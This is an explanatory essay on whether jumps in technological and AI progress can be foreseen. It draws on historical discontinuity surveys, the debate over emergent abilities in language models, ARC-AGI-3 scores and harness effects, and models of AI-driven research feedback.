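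The curve chosen to represent a trend can affect how early a technology appears as much as the data do. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts compared it with the largest warships of the Royal Navy and found it about 400 years early on an exponential trend. But warship sizes had been growing more like a hyperbola, which rises ever faster towards a vertical line, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, instead counted the 41 years until a longer ship appeared in 1899.

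Even with perfect data, the frequency of jumps would depend on the unit used to measure it. Large, robust jumps made up 1.4 percent of new records and about 14 percent of all progress, but they occurred at a rate of about 0.1 percent per trend per year. That yearly rate implies a chance of about 1 percent over the next decade for any one trend. But some of the trends include many centuries in which almost nothing happened, so a yearly rate probably understates the chance for a technology that people are working on intensively.

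### Sempere's survey of 50 technologies

A better estimate needs technologies that nobody selected for being abrupt. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technologies, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called the jump big for 12 of the 50, or 24 percent.

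These judgments are much looser than AI Impacts' calculations. Sempere guessed that about a third of his 12 big jumps would prove large and robust on closer study, which leaves four technologies out of 50, or 8 percent. He thought the robustness test was too strict, because it discards real jumps for which good data no longer exist. But he suspected that his own interest in the subject had led him to see too many jumps, which would make the figure too high.

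AI Impacts offered a rough check in a comment on Sempere's survey. Its own investigation had covered seven of the technologies he marked as plausibly having big jumps, and found large, robust jumps in three. If three sevenths of his 12 big jumps met that standard, about 10 percent of the 50 technologies would have had a large, robust jump. Seven cases are too few to distinguish this estimate from his guess of a third.

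Sempere also estimated how long jumps take to arrive. He left out printing and counted from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. The first big jump came after 88 years on average, with a range of 13 to 163 years. From this he estimated a chance of roughly 1 percent a year for a technology that will have a jump at some point. He estimated that about a tenth of technologies do, so the chance is about 0.1 percent a year for a technology about which nothing else is known.

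AI Impacts arrived at the same yearly figure, but partly by coincidence, because it chose trends for their jumps and followed them over much longer periods. Together, the two studies suggest that large jumps are uncommon in any given decade but common enough over a technology's whole history that a forecaster should not rule them out.

### What a forecaster could have known five years earlier

A low average frequency of jumps would matter less if forecasters could see particular jumps coming. AI Impacts' method tests only whether someone could have predicted a jump from earlier values of the same measure. A forecaster at the time could also have looked at scientific papers, prototypes and budgets.

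**Nuclear weapons.** Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. That jump equals about 7,000 years of progress on an exponential trend and around three million on a linear one, so measuring it in years is not very informative.

A forecaster in 1940 could have known that splitting uranium would release millions of times as much energy as the same weight of chemical explosive. Scientists had discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the measured masses of atoms implied how much energy it would release. But there was no prototype, and it was unclear whether anyone could produce enough of the necessary uranium or plutonium. The Manhattan Project, which eventually cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices, had not yet begun, and it was secret once it did.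 The forecaster could therefore have predicted that a nuclear weapon would be far beyond the trend if anyone built one, but she could not have predicted with any confidence that one would exist by 1945.

**High-temperature superconductors.** A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one, mercury, worked below 4.2 kelvin (about −269°C), and the record temperature then rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around 30 kelvin, and the next year a related compound, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, worked above 90.

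Five years before the jump, theory would have made a forecaster less likely to expect it. Physicists thought the leading theory of superconductivity, from 1957, ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin. There was no prototype either. The only useful warning came in 1986, when a ceramic, a kind of material no one had expected to be promising, reached the supposed limit. Its temperature was only about 26 years ahead of trend, but it gave researchers a new class of materials to search, and progress sped up to 5.7 kelvin a year.

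A forecaster extrapolating from past record bridge spans would have predicted a longest span of under 600 metres in 1931. But plans for the much longer George Washington Bridge already existed. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC*, the engineer Othmar Ammann's design dates from 1924, and the US War Department approved a central span of about 3,500 feet (1,067 metres). Construction began in 1927.

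People had discussed a bridge over the Hudson since the late nineteenth century, but cost had been an obstacle, according to Urban Archive's *George Washington Bridge ca. 1970*. Ammann reduced the cost by leaving out railways. His more flexible structure saved nearly $10 million more, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' page *George Washington Bridge*. By 1926, a forecaster could have found the size of the coming jump in a published design. The remaining doubt was whether the builders would get the money and finish on time.

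AI Impacts expected penicillin to have caused a jump in the treatment of syphilis, one of its main early uses. But it found no jump more than ten years ahead of trend in US syphilis deaths or cases. Deaths fell fastest shortly before penicillin could have been widely used. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", already worked about as well for patients who took it, but penicillin was far less unpleasant to take, which made people more likely to get treated.

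Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 but thought it suitable only for surface infections, and it was not widely used until the 1940s. A forecaster who recognised its potential five years before its wide use would have been right about the medicine but wrong to predict a sudden break in syphilis deaths. AI Impacts looked only at syphilis, so penicillin may still have produced a jump in the treatment of some other infection.

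In these four cases, evidence from outside the trend was a better guide to the size of a jump than to its date. Only the bridge had both a design and, by 1927, a builder. The superconductor case shows that an accepted theory can also make a forecaster confident of the wrong outcome.

### Trends that cross a threshold

Forecasters could have predicted some jumps from trends alone if they had followed more than one trend. For decades, the fastest way to carry a weapon across the Atlantic was by ship and later by aeroplane. The fastest aeroplane in AI Impacts' record, from 1945, flew at 288 knots. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, and Grace estimates that it would need a speed of at least about 7,000 knots to make the shortest crossing. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to beat the speed record by a huge margin.

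Rockets had been improving faster than aeroplanes for years before they could cross an ocean and so count towards the record for the fastest crossing. A forecaster who tracked their speed and range could have predicted the jump and roughly when it would come. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was similar. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was already about as fast as an ocean liner in 1903, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. By the time aeroplanes could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so, they were about four times as fast as the liners.

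Forecasters can therefore look for a fast-improving technology that does not yet meet the minimum requirement to count on the measure they are following. This also explains why four of the ten large jumps concern crossing the Atlantic, where anything with too short a range scores zero.

### Which measures jump, and what tends to come first

Features of products, such as the size of a ship, jumped more often than measures closer to a technology's purpose or value. Under AI Impacts' classification, the 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. One possible reason is that a feature can stay well below what is technically possible until somebody wants more of it. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired shells to a record altitude, but it was inaccurate and the shells carried little explosive.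 Such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the investigation, has described several patterns in major technological advances, though he had not tested these patterns rigorously. The first version of a new device is usually so bad that it has little practical value. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after about a month. Progress then often speeds up, because there are many easy ways to improve a new device. Major advances also tend to follow rapid but less famous progress. Explosive flashes were producing extremely intense light 15 to 20 years before the laser. Experts usually agree on what the problem is, but they typically disagree until the last moment about which methods will work.

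If the first version of a technology is usually poor, people have some time to react before the technology becomes important. Nuclear weapons were an exception. Their materials were so scarce and expensive that the designers had a strong reason not to build a useless test version, and they solved many practical problems before testing anything. The laser had a comparable physical advantage over older light sources, but building one was cheap, so its inventors could start with one that was not very useful.

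The patterns are less useful as warnings, because they were found by looking back at advances that succeeded. No one has counted how often rapid progress or disagreement among experts was not followed by a jump. As a made-up example, suppose that a large jump occurs in 1 percent of decades, and that rapid progress precedes 80 percent of jumps but also occurs in 20 percent of decades without a jump. A forecaster who sees rapid progress should then raise the probability of a jump from 1 percent to only about 4 percent. When jumps are this rare, any sign that is common in ordinary times will give mostly false alarms.

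A jump may be a sign of faster progress to come. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the link may also come from the method, because after growth speeds up, AI Impacts normally keeps measuring against the old rate until the third data point of the new phase. When records are far apart, a change in the rate alone can therefore be counted as a jump.

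### Objections to applying the record to AI

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the default chance of a particular jump quite low. It finds the arguments that AGI is different uncompelling, though not decisively so. But Grace wrote after the 2020 update that large jumps were more common than she had previously thought. The investigation included two AI trends. Chess programs' ratings never jumped more than ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition didn't do so in 2012 either, when a neural network called AlexNet famously improved on earlier results. Two trends are too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth, and the image-recognition record before AlexNet covered only two years.

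Critics object that the label "continuous" depends too much on hindsight. In a comment on Sempere's survey, one argued that anyone who digs through enough archives and measures can make almost any development look gradual, and asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. Sempere replied that he had not searched for smooth measures. He had counted radar as a jump even though it went through several versions during the Second World War, partly because it made German submarines much less effective. But the critic's point still applies to calculations based on a single measure, because a gradual improvement can overwhelm people who did not see it coming.

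Another objection is that AI has no close precedent, so historical averages reveal little about it. On this view, a forecaster before 1945 should have studied the physics of uranium and ignored the history of explosives. The nuclear case supports the objection about the size of the jump. But physics did not provide a date, and superconductor theory was misleading, so a forecaster who uses theory still needs some idea of how often abrupt advances succeed.

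In the same discussion, one participant argued that a jump in AI would require a jump in spending. A secret US effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, compared with roughly $100 million for the largest AI projects then. At the rate computing for AI was growing, that ten-thousandfold difference equaled slightly less than four years of progress. Another participant replied that several of the historical jumps AI Impacts had identified came from sudden investment, and that the possibility of a secret project deserved more study. The first answered that depending on a jump in investment made a jump in AI less likely, because such investment was unlikely.

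For AI, Sempere raised his estimate of the chance that the technology would ever have a large, robust jump from about 10 percent to 30 percent, and the yearly chance, if it does, from 1 percent to 2 percent. The adjusted figures give about a 5 percent chance of such a jump over a decade. He acknowledged that he had not derived the adjustment in a principled way.

All these estimates use thresholds that suit slow technologies. AI Impacts counted even a moderate jump only if it was worth at least ten years of progress. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or about a billionfold increase, which would take the horizon from 12 hours to about six million work-years. A jump worth one year would be only eightfold, from 12 hours to about 96, yet it would upset most of the forecasts that people now make about AI. The closest evidence on jumps that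 small is the yearly noise in Farmer and Lafond's cost data, which was worth about half a year of progress for transistors and a full year for DNA sequencing.

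## Abilities that appear suddenly while their inputs grow smoothly

AI Impacts mostly tracked physical quantities, such as the speed of a crossing or the length of a bridge, but researchers usually measure AI systems by the share of tasks they complete or questions they answer correctly. That share can rise suddenly even when the underlying ability has improved steadily, so a forecaster who looks only at the share may mistake steady progress for a break.

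### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 50 steps, a system must get every one right, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. The chance of completing the task is then p^50. In the table, each new model makes half as many errors per step as the last.

| Errors per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
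| 1.25% | 53% |
| 1% | 60% |

The last row shows a smaller improvement, to 99 percent reliability. Someone who tried each of the first four models on 100 such tasks would probably see no successes from the first two, about eight from the third and 28 from the fourth, even though the error rate halved with each model.

A real jump in ability would also show up in the individual steps. If one new model cut the error rate per step from 10 percent to 1.25 percent, that rate would depart from its trend. To tell a real jump from smooth improvement, researchers have to score the steps or test the system on shorter tasks. For people who need the whole task done, the change is sudden in both cases.

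A forecaster who knows the number of steps in a task can estimate the reliability of each step from a low score. One success in 200 attempts is a score of 0.5 percent, but the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.013 to 2.8 percent. If the task has 50 steps, taking the 50th root of each figure gives a reliability per step of 84 to 93 percent. If the next model halves the error rate per step, it should complete between 1 and 17 percent of the tasks. With no successes in 200 attempts, the forecaster learns only that reliability per step is probably below about 92 percent. This calculation simplifies real tasks, in which steps differ in difficulty and AI systems can notice and repair some of their mistakes.

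### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They collected published results from several families of language models and plotted each model's score against the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. On dozens of tasks, scores stayed near random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it.

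GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until its training used about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³, five times as many, so the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

Results on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show how a forecaster could go wrong. The largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suspected that their model's design was the cause and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without that change, using five to eight times as much training computation as the earlier models.

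Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had produced most of these jumps. Their explanation starts from a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Loss falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss per token is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct token, the chance of getting L tokens right in a row is about

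p^L = e^(−L × loss).

In the earlier 50-step example, as reliability rises from 90 to 99 percent, the loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010 and the chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.5 to 60 percent. The expected number of wrong tokens, L × (1 − p), falls from 5 to 0.5, which looks far less dramatic than the rise in the chance of a perfect answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy rose abruptly with model size for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by how many digits needed correcting, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance, which the smaller test had been too coarse to detect.

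Sparse data also made the curves look sharper. The researchers had access to only four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next. A steady rise across that gap would look like a jump because there was no model in between.

In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only when the answer exactly matches the right one, and the other only when the model ranks the right multiple-choice option first. That percentage depends partly on how often BIG-Bench used those metrics, though BIG-Bench scores many tasks in several ways. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, the jumps they examined disappeared. They could also create apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough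 metric.

The explanation works better for long answers than for multiple choice. On one question, the probability of the right option might rise from 20 to 30 to 38 to 42 percent across four increasingly large models, while a rival option stays at 40. The grade changes from wrong to right only at the last model, even though the improvement was gradual. But the total score on a test would still rise gradually unless most of its questions changed from wrong to right at about the same model size.

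Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved in small models whose scores were no better than chance. They thought scoring only partly explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long, exactly correct answer. They also couldn't use the loss to predict the model size at which a score would jump.

### The replies, and the dispute in 2025 and 2026

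The most direct reply was *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024). Du and colleagues tested models on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, at intermediate points in training, measuring accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. All three began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level, so switching to a continuous metric did not remove the threshold. They proposed calling an ability emergent if only models with lower loss have it.

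If this is right, forecasters could predict a future model's loss and look up which abilities appear at that level. But they could find the threshold for an ability only from a model that had already crossed it, which is too late to forecast when the ability will first appear.

In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that a jump in a test score proves little, but reports discontinuous behaviour in continuous measures taken inside small models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that a jump stops being unpredictable once a smoother metric reveals the underlying progress, not that harsh metrics are illegitimate.

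Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from the researchers' own university, concluded that AGI "will be foreseeable". That claim goes well beyond the experiments, in which Schaeffer and colleagues rescored answers from models that already existed. To foresee an ability, a forecaster has to choose the right smooth measure beforehand, extrapolate it past the largest existing model, and convert the result into predicted success on the task that matters.

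### Predicting abilities from smaller models

Forecasting the loss itself has gone well. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of code using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. Predicting abilities from loss is harder. OpenAI tried this on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computation. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), it extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate.

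Taking the logarithm removes the distortion in the many-steps example. If the pass rate is e^(−L × loss), its logarithm is −L × loss, which changes as smoothly as the loss does. The prediction was accurate on average, although some individual problems became harder for larger models before they became easier. OpenAI included only problems that every small model had solved at least once in many attempts, so the prediction's success is weak evidence that the method works for abilities that small models lack entirely.

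OpenAI also reported a reversal on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can recognise a sensible bet that happened to turn out badly. Accuracy had been falling as models grew, but it rose with GPT-4. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

Snell and colleagues (2024) proposed a different approach in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, for tasks on which small models score no better than chance. They gave small models extra training on the task itself, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size. They varied the amount of extra training to estimate how large a model would have to be to show the ability without it. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times the computation would have the ability. If companies quadrupled training computation every year, a fourfold prediction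 would give about one year's warning, and OpenAI's thousandfold prediction would give about five.

More recent methods have not closed this gap. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) models performance as a function of training computation and the amount of text supplied with a question. It reports a good fit on models excluded from the fitting, whose training computation spanned a factor of 1,000. This factor describes the range of models tested and does not mean that anyone forecast a model 1,000 times larger than those in the data.

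*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes predictions of task performance as much noisier than predictions of loss. One reason is that training after the main run can bring out abilities a model already had, so models trained with similar amounts of computation can perform very differently. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists several attempts to address such problems, including more flexible curves and two-stage methods that predict loss and then task scores, but concludes that reliable prediction is still difficult.

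OpenAI has since suggested tracking AI progress by the perplexity of its base models, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity would give forecasters a smooth series to extend, but they would still have to work out which abilities come with each level.

### ARC-AGI-3

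The ARC Prize Foundation builds tests that people find easy and AI systems find hard. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of small games on a coloured grid, in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, according to the foundation's report on that model, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

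The metric makes gains look steeper. If a typical successful human finishes a level in h actions and the AI system takes a, the system's score for the level is (h/a)², up to a cap slightly above the human result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. Later levels also count for more, and the first level of a five-level game contributes a fifteenth of the total score.

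Systems with different abilities could therefore both score 0.5 percent. On the 55 games used to test commercial models, a system would get about that much by finishing the first level of four games as efficiently as a person. A system that finished the first level of all 55 with 3.7 times as many actions as a person would get about the same score, even though it had learned to play far more games.

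The squared metric can't explain the whole rise. ARC Prize stops a system after five times the typical human number of actions, so each completed level earns at least (1/5)², or 4 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent in total, so it completed at most an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so GPT-6 Astra completed at least 62.7 percent under the same weighting. The share of levels solved therefore rose at least fivefold in six months.

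ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called the model a "step-function change". The foundation found that once a leading model had worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a human. It had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they solved. Working out the rules is close to all-or-nothing, so a modest improvement in that skill could turn many failures into nearly full marks.

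### Two test harnesses

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes down. With a harness that preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and summarises long histories, Astra scored 99.9 percent. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 percent with that harness.

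News reports compared the 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the comparison mixes an improvement in the model with a change in the test conditions. The comparable figures are 7.8 and 62.7 percent.

The effect of the harness was visible before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a July experiment on the easier public games. When OpenAI retained Sol's private reasoning and summarised its history, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The official harness discarded the reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out each game repeatedly.

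Even earlier evidence came at the test's release, when the foundation reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero on a version of one game under official conditions and 97.1 percent with a harness built by outside researchers. On another game it scored zero both ways. In a comment on Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, a trader cited an unverified score of about 80 percent for the same model on the public games with a fairly simple harness. The foundation rightly warned that the public games were easier and that a specialised harness might not work on unseen ones. Still, these results showed that a model with an official score near zero could sometimes play well if it had help keeping track of what it had learned.

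### What a forecaster could have extrapolated from near zero

The official scores alone gave forecasters little information. GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 percent and its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.4 percent. At a steady gain of 0.2 points per model, it would have taken more than 300 further models to reach 62.7 percent. If the score had doubled with each model, it would have taken about seven. OpenAI reached that score in two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

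A forecaster might do better with the *log-odds*, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score as a fraction. This scale stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. Repeating the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 gives a forecast of 0.8 percent for Sol, a tenth of its actual score. Repeating the step from GPT-5.5 to Sol gives 64 percent for Astra, which is almost exactly right. The second forecast may have succeeded by luck, since it relies on one earlier step and treats all model releases as equally far apart. Still, it suggests that the score became much more informative once it was no longer near zero.

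Scores on the first ARC test took four years to rise from 0 to 5 percent, according to a statement by the foundation's co-founder François Chollet, reproduced in Willison (2024). OpenAI's o3 then reached 87.5 percent in December 2024, in a very expensive configuration. On the second test, o3 scored 3 percent in 2025, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (ARC Prize, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6 percent on the same test later that year.

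These precedents suggested that scores would rise quickly once they started rising, but not when they would start. The rises may also partly reflect training on similar tasks, since the foundation suspects that leading models had trained, deliberately or not, on many tasks resembling the first two tests. During one evaluation, Gemini 3 used the tests' standard numbering of colours, although no one had given it that numbering. A jump in scores reveals less about general ability when it happens because a company has started training for the test.

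Some forecasters thought a rapid rise was plausible. On 17 June 2026, traders in Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, a small play-money market, put the chance of a model reaching 50 percent before January 2027 at 52 percent. Astra's score of 62.7 percent was early by that forecast, but not surprising. Traders thought above-human scores were less likely. In early May, those in Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* put the chance at 16 percent. One commenter there put it below 1 percent, and another expected the best score at the end of the year to be between 4 and 25 percent.

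### Epoch AI's argument about tasks that AI cannot yet do

The failure of simple extrapolation on ARC-AGI-3 fits an argument Epoch AI published a year earlier. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that trends are often the better guide to tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. He argues that they mislead forecasters about tasks AI cannot do at all, because people imagine future AI as a better version of current AI. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do left out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions, all prominent abilities by 2025.

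Erdil applies this to the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Acemoglu multiplies the share of work exposed to current AI by the share worth automating and the likely savings. Erdil finds this reasonable for a technology that only does today's tasks better, but he expects most of the future gains to come from tasks the calculation leaves out. The ten years are not over, so no one can yet tell who is right.

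ARC-AGI-3 supports Erdil's criticism of mechanical extrapolation. So do the low odds that forecasters gave in 2022 to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But people don't always extrapolate mechanically. The median forecast for FrontierMath was fairly close to the actual result, even though the best score was only 2 percent when the forecast was made. Traders in the Manifold market also allowed for a rise that a line through the early scores would not have predicted.

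Erdil's historical examples are also a biased sample, because he chose tasks that AI later learned to do. Someone who predicted in 2020 that AI would soon solve the first ARC test would have been wrong for four years. Erdil also said that AI systems still performed very poorly at robotics nine years after Ng's table.

Erdil proposes reasoning from the human brain instead of from trends. A person's brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30, and leading AI systems already train with more than that, so he infers that AI still needs better algorithms. Evolution took at most 10⁴⁵ operations to produce the brain's algorithms. He assumes that the number of operations people need to find equally good ones is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between the number they have already used and that maximum. If people had used 10³⁰ operations and the total grew a thousandfold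 by 2030, they would cover three of the remaining 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20 percent chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model and gets a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030, but says the true figure should be significantly higher because companies can compensate for worse algorithms with more computation.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, for which there is little evidence. It also gives no dates for particular tasks, though Erdil suggests that AI first masters those where it has more data than people do and where its algorithms fall least short of theirs. ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to remove the advantage of data by making every game new, so his rule seems to imply that AI would master it late. But GPT-6 Astra nearly mastered it within six months, at least with the more helpful harness.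 The rule could still hold if developers had trained their models on many similar games.

A fairer test of Erdil's argument would use tasks that someone had listed before AI could do them. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. Forecasters could estimate how long scores tend to stay near zero by checking when later models learned each task and which tasks they still fail.

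## Whether a break can be foreseen from its causes

Scores near zero say little about when AI will learn a task, and the historical frequency of jumps gives no dates. A forecaster can also study what drives progress and look for a coming change there. Economists have examined this approach closely, because unforeseen shifts are the worst source of systematic error in their forecasts. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six conditions for forecasting a break:

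1. The break is predictable, meaning that it has causes and the causes come first.
2. Information about those causes exists.
3. The forecaster has that information when making the forecast.
4. The forecasting model includes it.
5. There is a workable way to choose the right model.
6. The forecast is accurate enough to be useful, with a reliable measure of its uncertainty.

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 met only some of these. It was caused by an undersea earthquake off Sumatra, which resulted from built-up stress in the fault, but nobody had the information to predict that earthquake at the time. Once the wave was moving, detectors could have provided warning for the coasts in its path, but the Indian Ocean had none, unlike the Pacific. It has them now, and scientists can use their data and the physics of waves to calculate when and where a tsunami will hit, within small margins.

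Economic breaks are harder to foresee. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2010, some causes were visible, such as risky mortgages and heavy borrowing by banks. Some, including huge loans that banks kept off their balance sheets, became known only later. Other causes were decisions that could have gone the other way, such as letting the bank Lehman Brothers fail. Castle and colleagues admit they have no clear-cut example of anyone forecasting an economic break before it happened.

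They separate the ordinary forces that move a variable from the events that change how those forces work. In Britain, prices, incomes and interest rates normally explained how much money people held. Then the Banking Act of 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on instant-access accounts, and the demand for money shifted. Economists who followed only the usual variables would have missed the cause. For AI, computing power and benchmark scores are ordinary forces, while a new training method or an export ban could change how they affect progress.

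### Adapting after a break has begun

When forecasters don't foresee a break, Castle and colleagues suggest trying to predict how it will unfold once it has started. If that fails, they say, forecasters need a method that stops them from repeating the same error.

In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry describe how a run of growing forecast errors, all in the same direction, warns that the slope of a trend may have changed. A single jump in level would leave an error of constant size. The forecaster first corrects each new forecast for the latest error, then replaces these corrections with a new trend.

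The method works quickly only if the measurements are precise. If the doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from six months to three, the old trend line would be too low by a factor of two after six months. METR's error margins for a recent model are often that wide in each direction, so a forecaster would probably need about a year to recognise the change.

### When feedback makes growth accelerate

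An upward break could come from AI systems speeding up the research that improves them. Whether this makes growth accelerate depends on the returns to research, which forecasters call r. Forethought, a research organisation, defines r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, output doubles twice, and if r is 0.5, input must double twice for output to double once. For AI software, output usually means *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of ability.

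The threshold is r = 1 when AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research they do each month. If A is efficiency and I is cumulative research input, then A is proportional to I^r, and I grows at a rate proportional to A. The proportional growth rate of A is therefore proportional to A^(1 − 1/r), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

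| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long |
| 0.7 | 35% longer |
| 1 | the same |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| 2 | 29% shorter |

In this simplified model, an r of about 1.18 would make each doubling of software efficiency take 10 percent less time than the last. The AI Futures Project's first model had the same pattern for the time horizon. A small error in r can therefore change whether forecast growth fades, stays steady or accelerates.

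Growth of this kind would become infinite in finite time if r stayed above 1, which is physically impossible. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape well before that. They don't know where those frictions would begin to matter, so AI systems could improve a great deal or very little during the steep part of the curve.

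### What could hold the feedback back

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so if a million AI researchers share the same chips, most of them may have to wait. Economists call two inputs *complements* when more of one is of little use without the other, and *substitutes* when one can replace the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how far computing power and research labour can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two are substitutes in one version of the paper's economic model. They are complements in the other, which accounts for experiments growing along with the best AI models, and the data were not enough to determine which version is right.

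The difference can decide the outcome. A calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the labour multiplies total research input by 2^(1/3), an increase of only 26 percent. This divides the effective returns by about three, bringing them below 1.

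Tasks that only people can do are another possible bottleneck. If they take up a tenth of a project's time and nothing can replace them, infinitely fast AI on everything else makes the project at most ten times faster. But in the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology shrinks the set of tasks that need a person, as well as getting more research out of each chip. If those tasks came to take up only a twentieth of the project's original time, the maximum speedup would rise to twentyfold. The model leaves out the need for chips to run experiments, so it can't show whether a lack of computing power would stop the process first.

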